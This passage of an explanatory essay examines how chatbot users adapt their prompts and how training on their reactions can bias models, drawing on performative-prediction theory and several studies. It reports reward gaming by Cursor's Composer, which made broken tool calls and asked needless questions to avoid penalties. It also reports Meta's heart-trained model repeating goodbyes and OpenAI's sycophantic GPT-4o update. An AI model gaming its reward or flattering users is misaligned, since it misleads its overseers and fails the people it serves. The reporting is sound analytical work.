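| Satisfied after an adapted prompt | 160 | 560 |
| All satisfied users | 560 (56%) | 710 (71%) |

Satisfaction rises by 15 percentage points, although the model and the users' tasks stay the same. The training data change more. If the company trains its next model on successful conversations, adapted prompts make up 29% of them in the first week and 79% a year later. This is a case of *distribution shift*, in which the mix of prompts a model receives comes to differ from the mix in its training or test data.

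The 71% figure correctly describes how often people are satisfied now. But the extra 15 points came from users learning how to write for the model, so it would be a mistake to credit the model with them.

### Restoring the original mix

To check whether the model has improved, the company can weight each type of prompt $k$ so that the mix matches the first week's:

$$w_k = \frac{\text{original share of } k}{\text{current share of } k}$$

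Plain prompts get a weight of 0.8/0.3 = 2.67, and adapted prompts get 0.2/0.7 = 0.286. The 150 users satisfied after a plain prompt then count as 400, and the 560 satisfied after an adapted one count as 160. The weighted satisfaction rate is therefore 560 out of 1,000, or 56%, which correctly shows no improvement.

Correcting the bias requires a way to tell instructions users give out of habit from those that reflect a real need. "80 words at most" could come from a tenant who writes it out of habit or from a student with a strict word limit. The company could compare each user's wording with their first few conversations, but that won't reveal habits they picked up from another chatbot.

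The correction also works only if enough plain prompts remain. If they fall to 1% of traffic, only ten remain in a week and each gets a weight of 80, so a single user can move the estimate by eight percentage points. If none remain, the weight is undefined (0.8 divided by zero), and the log can no longer be used to measure how well the model handles plain prompts.

Even before that, the remaining plain prompts may stop being typical. Suppose people with hard tasks adapt first, so the last 300 plain prompts are mostly easy questions and the model answers 70% of them well. Reweighting then gives 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 80% = 72%, which looks like a 16-point improvement even though the model has not improved.

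Weights can also rebalance training data, but counting an example 2.67 times doesn't add information. If nobody asks about tax in plain words any more, extra weight on plain questions about recipes won't help a model much with plain questions about tax.

Some companies use quotas instead. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. When Meta selects conversations for training, at least 10% must be first turns, and no character may supply more than 3%. The first rule is meant to improve first impressions, but it also guarantees that the data includes some prompts that can't be repairs.

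The same report includes evidence against relying on old prompts. Meta trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent prompts did 10.6% better on Meta's measure of how deeply users engage. These prompts include the conversation so far, so the benefit may have come from the latest model's replies rather than users' wording. Still, a company with such a result will prefer recent traffic, where users have had the most time to adapt.

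### Users who leave

Adapted prompts can become the majority in a log even if no user changes how they write. Suppose 800 users always write plain prompts, 200 always write adapted ones, and each user sends one request a week. If 50% of plain prompts and 20% of adapted prompts get bad answers, and half the users who get a bad answer leave for good, the chatbot loses 25% of the first group and 10% of the second every week.

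After 12 weeks, about 25 plain writers and 56 adapted writers remain. Adapted prompts make up 69% of traffic and satisfaction is 71%, almost the same as when users learned, even though 92% of the users have left.

Reweighting gives 56% here too, because the example assumes that the plain writers who stayed are just like those who left. In practice, those who left probably had harder tasks or less patience, and reweighting the people who stayed can't fully correct for that.

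It helps to follow everyone who started in the same week and report how many still use the product. That would show the loss of 92%, but not the reasons for it. In their DALL-E experiment, Jahani and colleagues limited a related bias by analysing only each participant's first ten prompts, so that persistent people didn't count for more. They could also require participants to make ten attempts before being paid, but a company can't require that of its customers.

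### Users who stay but say nothing

Most people who stay never rate an answer, and those who do are not typical. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34% of answers were satisfactory, compared with 83% after correction. Their method groups conversations by topic and estimates the quality $q_c$ of the answers in each topic $c$. It then weights each topic by its share $\pi_c$ of all conversations instead of its share of ratings:

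$$\bar{Q} = \sum_c \pi_c q_c$$

That corrects for topics that attract many ratings, but dissatisfied users may also be more likely to click within a topic. The clicks alone can't show how much more likely. Suppose 1,000 conversations about tax bring in ten thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. Each row below would produce exactly those clicks:

| Users who are satisfied | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click |
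|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 56% | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 1.25% | 20% |

Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add rough response rates from outside the data. They tested the method on a public dataset, simulating the clicks and treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality. A simple average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, while the corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13. Without the outside information, the Bayesian versions they tested were still off by 22 to 33 points.

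They argue that any company can get the necessary rates from its own feedback channel. That seems too optimistic, because the same counts of thumbs ratings fit all three rows of the table. To find the rates, a company would need to ask a random sample of users, including those who hadn't clicked, whether they were satisfied.

The same problem affects implicit feedback such as copying, and *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes a correction. People often copy a factual answer they like but rarely copy a reply in a casual chat. Let $y$ be the estimated chance that a user liked an answer, and $t$ the chance that they would act on it. If they didn't copy the answer, the chance that they liked it anyway is

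$$\frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

With $y$ at 80%, the probability that an uncopied answer is good is 29% if people usually copy answers of that kind ($t$ = 90%) and 79% if they rarely do ($t$ = 5%). The method trains the reward model on these probabilities instead of treating every uncopied answer as bad. It removes the bias only if the probabilities are right. The researchers again tested it on simulated feedback.

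### Credit for the last attempt

So far, each request has been a single prompt. If all 400 users whose plain prompt failed in the first week tried again with an adapted prompt, which works 80% of the time, 320 more conversations would succeed, for a total of 880 out of 1,000. A company that judges whole conversations would then report an 88% success rate, although only 56% of first prompts succeeded.

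If it keeps only the last exchange of each successful conversation for training, 480 of its 880 examples (55%) contain adapted prompts, although only 20% of users started with one. In 320 of them, the user's original wording is missing. The next model would learn to respond to "80 words at most" from data that omits the user's first request for a short email.

Useful earlier steps also go unrewarded. If the model had asked the tenant how long the boiler had been off, the tenant's thanks would have counted as feedback on the email, not on the question that made it possible.

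One remedy is to pair the first prompt with the final answer, so that the model learns to write a short email when someone asks for a short email. This makes sense if the user's correction only spelled out what the first prompt implied, but it does harm if the correction added a fact. A model trained to answer the tenant's first message with "the boiler has been off since Monday" would learn to invent dates. So a person or another model has to check whether the first prompt contained enough information for the final answer.

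### Blunt users count for more

If a company treats angry messages as a sign of bad answers, people who express anger easily will supply most of its labels. Let 20% of users be blunt and 80% polite, and let the chatbot fail both groups 44% of the time, as it did in the first week. Blunt users complain openly after 60% of failures and polite users after 10%:

| Per 1,000 answers | Blunt users | Polite users |
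|---|---|---|
| Answers received | 200 | 800 |
| Failures | 88 | 352 |
| Open complaints | 53 | 35 |

The bluntest fifth of users supply 60% of the complaints, so a model trained to avoid those complaints would learn mainly what annoys blunt users. If these users also tend to write plain prompts, this could offset some of the bias towards adapted prompts, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

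In principle, the company could weight each complaint by one divided by the user's chance of complaining. The weight is 1.67 for blunt users and 10 for polite ones, so the blunt users' 53 complaints would count as 88 and the polite users' 35 as 352, which are the true numbers of failures. But to know how often polite users complain after a failure, the company must already know how often the model fails them. The company also can't calculate a weight for users who never complain, because their chance of complaining is zero.

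A classifier may also mistake ordinary bluntness for dissatisfaction. Customers in *Mind the Gap* were less polite to chatbots than to human agents, so a classifier trained on chats between people could overestimate anger in messages to chatbots.

The reward model's input usually includes the earlier turns, so the model may learn to use the user's tone as a shortcut for judging the answer. If bad answers often follow messages in all capitals in the training data, the model may give a low score to any answer in a conversation with such messages. The company can test for this by rewriting the user's earlier messages in a neutral tone and checking whether the same answer gets a different score.

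### First-attempt tests and A/B tests

A company can avoid many of these problems by testing every model on the same set of prompts, each the first that a new user sent to the chatbot. In the example, the model would score 50% on the plain prompts in that set every time, however much the traffic changed. The company would need people other than the original users to grade the answers, and it would have to update the set as topics change. First prompts also aren't always plain, because new users may bring habits from a different chatbot.

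Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that users played by a language model were always polite and mostly formal, while real people usually wrote in a neutral tone and used formal and conversational language about equally. A test set written by a model could therefore lack the curt prompts that the company wants to keep.

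An A/B test gives both versions the same mix of users and prompts, but people in the test still write the way they learned to write for the old model. Suppose a new model satisfies 75% of plain prompts and 65% of adapted ones:

| Satisfied users | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| If 20% of prompts are adapted | 56% | 73% |
| If 70% of prompts are adapted | 71% | 68% |

The new model loses the test by three points because 70% of prompts are now adapted. If the company had released it anyway, users might have gone back to plain prompts, and satisfaction would then have risen to 73%.

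A longer test may reveal this bias, but Meta's tests of its AI characters lasted only seven days. Comparing the models separately among new users would help, since they have had less time to adapt to the old model. A company can also run prompts written for each model on both models, as Jahani and colleagues did. They reran all the prompts in the same period so that unannounced changes to the models wouldn't distort the comparison.

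### Training on several writing styles

Another option is to make the next model less dependent on wording. In *Mind the Gap*, two Amazon researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, to identify from a customer's first message what they wanted. They trained it on 13,000 messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. They also had Claude rewrite the training messages in a terse style ("paris next month. flights hotels?") and an elaborate one.

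Compared with training on the original messages, training on all three styles together raised accuracy by 2.9%. Training on the terse style alone lowered it by 2.6%, and training on the elaborate style alone lowered it by 1.8%. The drop for the terse style is surprising, because customers do write more tersely to chatbots. Variety in the training data may matter more than a close match to how customers write, or the rewriting may have removed useful details.

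These differences are small, at most about 40 of the 1,357 messages. The combined training set was also three times as large, so some of the benefit may have come from additional training. Rewriting customers' messages to resemble messages to human agents, just before the model processed them, lowered accuracy by 1.9%. Automatic rewriting had also backfired with DALL-E 3.

In the traffic example, the company could have a model write plain versions of the 560 successful adapted prompts and train on both versions. This would put plain wording back into the data without waiting for users to write it. But if a plain version leaves out a fact that the answer uses, training on it would again teach the model to invent facts.

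### When the model changes the data

The corrections so far deal with one model at a time. But over several releases, each model influences what users write, and the company trains the next model on what they wrote. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyze such loops mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it changes the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

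Let $\theta$ stand for a model's internal settings, and let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that appears once people use that model. If $\ell(z; \theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a piece of data $z$, its average loss after release is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z; \theta)$$

Perdomo and colleagues call this the *performative risk*. The settings appear twice because they determine both the model's answers and the data it faces. But a company that retrains on its latest log chooses the model that would have done best on the *previous* model's data:

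$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z; \theta)$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that its deployment produces returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data that its own deployment would produce.

The two models in the A/B test show that a stable model may not be optimal. Suppose users settle at 70% adapted prompts with the old model and 20% with the new one. On the old model's traffic, the old model satisfies 71% and the new one would satisfy 68%, so a company that relies on its log keeps the old model. The old model is therefore stable, but it isn't optimal, because the new one would satisfy 73% on its own traffic. The new model is also stable, because the old one would satisfy only 56% on the new model's traffic. The company therefore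 keeps whichever model it released first.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable point if the loss and the data behave well enough:

- The loss is *strongly convex*, which means it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Its curvature is at least $\gamma$.
- The loss is also *smooth*, so its slope changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the settings or the data change.
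- The data have limited *sensitivity*. Changing the settings by one unit moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$.
- The sensitivity is low enough, with $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$.

The bowl shape of the loss reduces the distance between successive models, while the shift in the data increases it. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is 0.6, a distance of 10 shrinks to at most 6, then 3.6, then about 2.2.

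If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining switches the model's prediction between 1 and 0 forever.

Under similar assumptions, every stable point lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of the optimum, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. So a stable point is nearly as good as the optimum if users barely react to the model, but it can be much worse if they react strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees, but to the point with the highest performative risk.

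Language models don't meet these conditions, because their loss isn't convex in their billions of settings. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any assumption fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its settings. That suits chatbots better, since users react to the answers they see.

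We also don't know how sensitive users are. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, people adjusted their style to chatbots no more than they would to another person. That suggests users are modestly sensitive, but the study measured changes within conversations, not habits that build up over months.

### Can retraining correct itself?

A more hopeful result comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Hardt assumes that an outcome depends partly on the model's own prediction $f_t$ and partly on something the model can't change, such as the real quality of an answer, $f^*$. If the strengths of these two influences are $\beta$ and $\alpha$, each retraining gives

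$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1 + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a penalty that the company adds to keep predictions small. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the previous theorem.) Predictions settle down if the size of $\beta$ is less than $1 + \delta$. With $\beta$ = 1.5 they grow without limit if there is no penalty, but a penalty of 1 is enough to stop this. They end up proportional to $f^*$, so the model ranks answers correctly even if its scores are too high or too low.

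This depends on the feedback being equally strong everywhere. Suppose answers to plain and adapted prompts both have an underlying quality of 0.3, but the feedback strength is 0.25 for plain prompts and 0.5 for adapted ones. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 0.3/0.75 = 0.4 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the answers to adapted prompts wrongly look better.

Hardt also assumes that no type of prompt disappears. As long as every type still occurs, their proportions don't matter, because the predictor can learn each type separately. Once plain prompts disappear, the predictor has no data on them, and reweighting fails too. Real models have limited data and use the same parameters for all prompts, so their predictions for rare prompts may get worse well before those prompts disappear.

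In Hardt's model, a company can measure the feedback by retraining twice. If predictions rise by 0.10 the first time and 0.06 the second, with no penalty, the feedback is 0.6. The calculation is unreliable if users or topics change for other reasons between retrainings. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops margins of error for such estimates and discusses language models that help produce their own training data. According to the paper, uncertainty in one round carries over into the next.

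The model may also change what users like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which users pick the best of several outputs, the company trains on their picks, and users' tastes drift towards what the model produces. If the company trains only on the picks, any type of output with a large enough head start eventually replaces all the others.

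A small preference is enough to cause this, even if tastes never change. Suppose a model writes half its emails in a formal style and half in a casual one. Users choose between two emails at a time, and when the pair has one of each style, they pick the formal one 55% of the time. If each new model copies the mix of styles among the chosen emails, about 95% of emails are formal after 30 rounds, even though users picked the casual email in 45% of mixed pairs.

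Wei and colleagues prove that mixing in enough *reference data*, which come from outside the loop, leads to the same outcome wherever the process starts. Plain prompts and answers from before users adapted could serve as reference data. Given their bound on how strongly the model reacts to its own last version, the guarantee would require reference data to make up more than five sixths of the mix. Their bounds are very cautious, so much less may be enough in practice. They tested the theory on small image generators and GPT-2, not on a chatbot with real users.

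### People who play to the algorithm

The best experimental evidence that users change their feedback to suit an algorithm comes from music recommendation. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analyzed the results from 657. They told some participants that the algorithm gave particular weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it gave particular weight to listening time. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone.

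People in the first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs in five minutes, compared with 6.4 in the second. The second group's instructions didn't mention likes, but its members still used them less than people who had received no information. So the amount of feedback people gave on the same songs depended on what they believed about the algorithm.

Half of the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped more songs, probably to teach the algorithm faster. One participant who hated a song gave it a thumbs-up to get similar bands, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm".

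Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that the information about the algorithm mattered more to participants who expected recommendations, as it should have if people were simply acting in their own interest. Some participants may have carried over habits from Spotify, and others may just have cooperated with the instructions.

In a follow-up survey, about 47% of respondents described similar behaviour on real platforms. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

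Chatbot users usually want a better answer now, like the tenant who rewrites a prompt to improve an email, whereas the music listeners gave feedback to get better songs later. A tenant who gave a decent email a thumbs-down to teach the model to be brief would be a closer parallel. The experiment still suggests a risk for companies that collect ratings. If a chatbot starts telling users that it learns from their ratings, the number of ratings may change even if the answers stay the same.

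### Which steps have evidence behind them?

Meta's report contains direct evidence that preference data change over time. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with human annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its latest batch of stored chats, but on only 56–58% from the next three batches. For comparisons that annotators made while chatting, agreement fell from 61% to 50–51%, no better than guessing. Users' adaptation may have contributed, but the chatbot and the answers that annotators compared were also changing over the same months.

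The other steps vary in how well researchers have tested them:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A new model leads people to write differently | Shown by experiment for image generators; chatbot logs show habits but not their cause |
| Adapted prompts get better results | Shown for copying a picture with DALL-E 3, but not for designing a logo |
| Preference data change between releases | Shown for Meta's AI characters, with several possible causes |
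| Training on a single writing style lowers accuracy | Small losses in sorting customers' messages |
| Training on adapted prompts makes a chatbot worse at plain ones | Inferred |
| The bias grows over several releases | Theory and simulations |

The fifth step matters most because without it, adaptation would distort a company's measurements but not its models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues raised this possibility for Midjourney in 2023 and left testing it to future work.

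## What has happened when models were trained on users' reactions?

Researchers and companies have trained models on complaints, praise, hearts, thumbs ratings and accepted edits, and most report that the models improved. But such training can improve a model for other reasons, such as a stronger model having written the new answers. Where researchers checked for this, the gain from users' reactions was usually much smaller than the headline figure. Companies that trained on live reactions got more of the reactions they rewarded, though not always because the answers were better.

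### Rewriting answers to meet complaints

Liu and colleagues tested whether it helps to use the content of a complaint as well as the fact that someone complained. They took 1,000 exchanges with complaints from each of two logs, LMSYS and WildChat. GPT-4o mini then wrote one set of new answers from the user's prompt alone and another from the prompt, the original answer and the complaint. For the boiler email, GPT-4o mini would answer the tenant's request again with the first method, and would also use "80 words at most" and "since Monday" with the second.

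A reward model then compared the answers, either with the complaint in view or without it. These are the results for LMSYS:

| How often the first answer won | Complaint shown | Complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten from the prompt alone, against the original | 81% | 86% |
| Rewritten using the complaint, against the original | 89% | 61% |
| Rewritten using the complaint, against rewritten from the prompt alone | 48% | 19% |

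The 19% isn't surprising, since a judge who doesn't know about the word limit may think a 76-word email is too short. The 48% is more of a problem, because the complaint gave no advantage even when the judge could see it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in 2026 that judges often miss corrections of this kind, but they only had models revise answers and did not train any.

Liu and colleagues did. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each version. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, whose requests are longer and more complex. The table shows the models trained on WildChat:

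| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random prompts, rewritten from the prompt alone | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Prompts that drew complaints, rewritten from the prompt alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Prompts that drew complaints, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |
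| Original answers, labelled by praise or complaint | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |

Rewriting with the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it did worse than both kinds of rewriting without it, and Vicuna fell below its starting score. Results on the LMSYS data were similar, except that the complaint didn't help Mistral on MT-Bench either. Mistral's large improvement on WildBench came mostly from imitating GPT-4o mini, since random prompts with no complaints produced the largest gain.

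The last row shows the results of training on the original answers with KTO. This method makes a model more likely to write answers like those marked good and less likely to write answers like those marked bad, and it doesn't need pairs of answers. The training hardly changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess what users leave unsaid, which may make it follow clear, detailed instructions less closely. This is plausible, because the model was given only the first prompt in training but had to imitate an answer that reflected the later complaint. A plain request for pasta, for example, would be paired with the vegan recipe that the user asked for later. Bias in the judge is a weaker explanation for why the models trained on complaints gained on one test and lost on the other, because GPT-4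 judged both tests with the same instructions.

### Where the reported gains came from

In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported much better results from praise. They trained three models on 8,448 answers that users had praised in LMSYS. For each model, a person compared 100 pairs of answers from the trained and original versions without knowing which was which. The trained versions won 69%, 81.5% and 77% of the comparisons.

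Those original versions were base models, which hadn't been trained to chat, so almost any sample of chat would help them. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen chats instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the base model 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers. The gap was four points with a second judge and six with a third. Adding answers that users had called wrong raised the win rates by another one to four points, depending on the judge.

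*WildFeedback* used users' complaints to build preference pairs. GPT-4 summarized what the complaining user seemed to want, such as concise and direct answers, and wrote a new answer with that summary in its instructions. The new answer counted as preferred and the original as rejected. The researchers first trained models to imitate the preferred answers, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

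Training with user complaints raised the win rate of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 15.4% to 32.4% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult technical questions. But training without complaints, on GPT-4's answers to prompts from a standard dataset, raised it to 30.5%, so the complaints account for at most about two points of the 17-point gain. Complaints mattered more when Qwen 2 wrote its own training answers. Its win rate rose from 24.9% to 36.1% with complaints and to 29.2% without them.

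The paper says models trained on complaints consistently did better than those trained without them, but its scores include exceptions. On the AlpacaEval 2 test, for example, Qwen 2 trained with GPT-4's answers scored 39.4% with complaints and 40.6% without. The two datasets also contain different prompts, so the gains may partly reflect what people asked rather than what they complained about.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, ran a closer comparison. They had Llama 3.1 8B revise answers in WildChat whenever the user tried again with new information or a correction, and trained the same model to prefer the revision. A control version rewrote the answers without seeing the old answer or the user's message:

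| Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained | Rewritten from scratch | Rewritten with the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 20.9% | 34.7% | 35.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Simulated judgement of WildChat users | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |

On the first two tests, nearly all the improvement came without the users' messages. The messages helped more on the third, where OpenAI's o3 model summarized a user's tastes from earlier conversations and then judged which answer that user would like, but they accounted for only 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained. Ten people also preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time, but this result doesn't separate the improvement due to the messages from the rest.

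Jin and colleagues dropped every revision that a reward model scored below the original, and filtered the remaining pairs for quality. Without this filtering, the gains shrank from roughly 20 points to about three. Much of the useful information may therefore have come from the reward model, which was trained on other people's judgements.

Their data also pairs users' reactions with answers those users never saw. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to fit around them. A user who objected to a long answer from ChatGPT may therefore appear to be objecting to a shorter one from Llama.

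These details make the contrast with Liu and colleagues' results look smaller. The studies with the largest gains started from weak models, filtered the data heavily or included the benefit of imitating a stronger model in their gains. The training method probably matters too. The models that Liu and colleagues trained on the content of complaints learned only by imitating good answers, whereas Jin and colleagues got better results from training on pairs than from imitation. Complaints should also help much more when a test rewards what users asked for later than when it rewards only what they asked for at first.

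Jin and colleagues also compared training on data from 1,268 users with training on a similar amount from ten. The data from the larger group produced better results on the simulated judgements. Few other findings bear directly on the risk that a handful of frequent complainers will shape a model for everyone.

### Learning from the next message without a label

A classifier that sorts messages into praise and complaints makes many mistakes. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without one. Their method shows a model the conversation up to an answer and calculates how likely it was to write each token of that answer. It then repeats the calculation with the user's next message added to the prompt. If $x$ is the conversation, $o$ the next message and $y_i$ a token in the answer, the training signal is

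$$A_i = \ln \frac{p(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. A positive value makes the token more likely in future and a negative value makes it less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks for YES or NO only, the model writes "YES, water is wet," and the user repeats the instruction. Suppose the model had a 60% chance of writing the comma after "YES", but only a 3% chance once it has seen the repeated instruction. The signal for the comma is ln(0.03/0.6), or about −3, so training discourages the model from continuing after "YES". If the user had instead asked an unrelated question, the two probabilities would be nearly equal and the model would hardly change.

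The researchers trained models on about 50,000 exchanges from the conversations that *WildFeedback* selected. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. When trained on a random sample of WildChat instead, its gains were smaller, and its score on difficult technical prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on the technical prompts.

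These gains are modest, but they can't have come from copying a stronger model. Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the answers in the log, many of which came from GPT-3.5, lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. A simulated user who liked short, casual answers preferred the trained model to the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed this user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. This speed helps if the reactions are a good guide, but a misleading reaction can also affect the model quickly. In the boiler conversation, the date the tenant added later could teach the model not to leave blanks for missing facts.

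### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta trained on real users' hearts and then tested the results on live users. Han and colleagues combined three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance of a heart. They kept the weights of the first two at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the third:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
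| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Since only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, an increase of 28% means about 280 more hearts per million prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can give several of the hearts.

Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained model sometimes said goodbye over and over to users who hadn't finished talking. Both trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

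However, the goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. If such messages get hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the other 26 points probably came from a warmer tone, since the answers became more cheerful and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answer length barely changed, so it can't be the reason.

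The version with 28% more hearts had a warmer tone, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety fell too. Han and colleagues nevertheless write in the introduction that training on hearts kept the model helpful and safe. The reward model sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, which might stop the goodbyes, but they left this for future work.

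### A new version every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a much faster loop at Cursor. The company turns developers' responses to edits by Composer, its coding model, into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it and releases it if nothing has clearly got worse. The cycle takes about five hours. The paper reports that users kept more edits and sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, which suggests that the reward measures these behaviours.

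Cursor had already used a similar approach for Tab, which predicts a developer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains that the reaction is whether the developer accepts or rejects the suggestion. That is easier to interpret than a follow-up message, and it doesn't depend on how politely someone writes.

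Composer learned to exploit the reward in two ways. The first was to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Coding models do part of their work through tool calls, such as commands to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with a broken call, so Composer avoided the penalty for failing. Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. On a task that the model completes 20% of the time, a real attempt gets an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call gets 0. A broken call is better on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

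The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it risked nothing by asking a clarifying question. Composer asked more questions and made fewer edits, and the share of answers with edits would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't changed the reward. Some of those questions must have been useful, because a request like the tenant's first one is missing a fact. But you can't tell a useful question from one that only postpones the risk of a complaint by counting complaints.

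Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's cheating is more likely to be caught in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done. Their argument is only partly convincing, because they found the fall in edits through their own monitoring, and a developer who answers an unnecessary question may never complain about it.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

The best-known failure began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By April 29, the company had replaced it with an earlier version.

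The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

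A simple example shows how an extra reward can do this without anyone removing the old one. Say the tenant asks whether to stop paying rent until the landlord fixes the boiler. A careful answer warns that this could lead to eviction, and an encouraging one says the tenant is right to fight back. The primary signal scores them 0.8 and 0.5, and the thumbs signal, which has a weight of $w$, scores them 0.4 and 0.9. The encouraging answer gets the higher total reward if

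$$0.5 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.4w$$

or whenever $w$ is more than 0.6. Below that weight, training favours the careful answer. (The scores are invented.)

OpenAI's automatic tests before release did not reveal the problem. The company also has people try out each model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had told these testers to look at tone and style but had not explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy. Some of them still felt that the model was slightly "off", but users in the A/B tests liked the new version, and those results persuaded the company to release it.

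Those A/B tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, which were also part of the new reward, so they were not independent of the training. OpenAI gave less weight to the testers' unease, which was a more independent warning.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback, with heavy weight on long-term satisfaction, and to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. Its second explanation, published a few days later, was more cautious about the cause and said only that each of the changes "may have played a part".

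That caution seems right. To find out how much the thumbs signal contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same update without it, and neither account reports such a test. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), the second account also says that companies should test for behaviour and personality problems as they test for safety risks, and this lesson holds whichever change mattered most.

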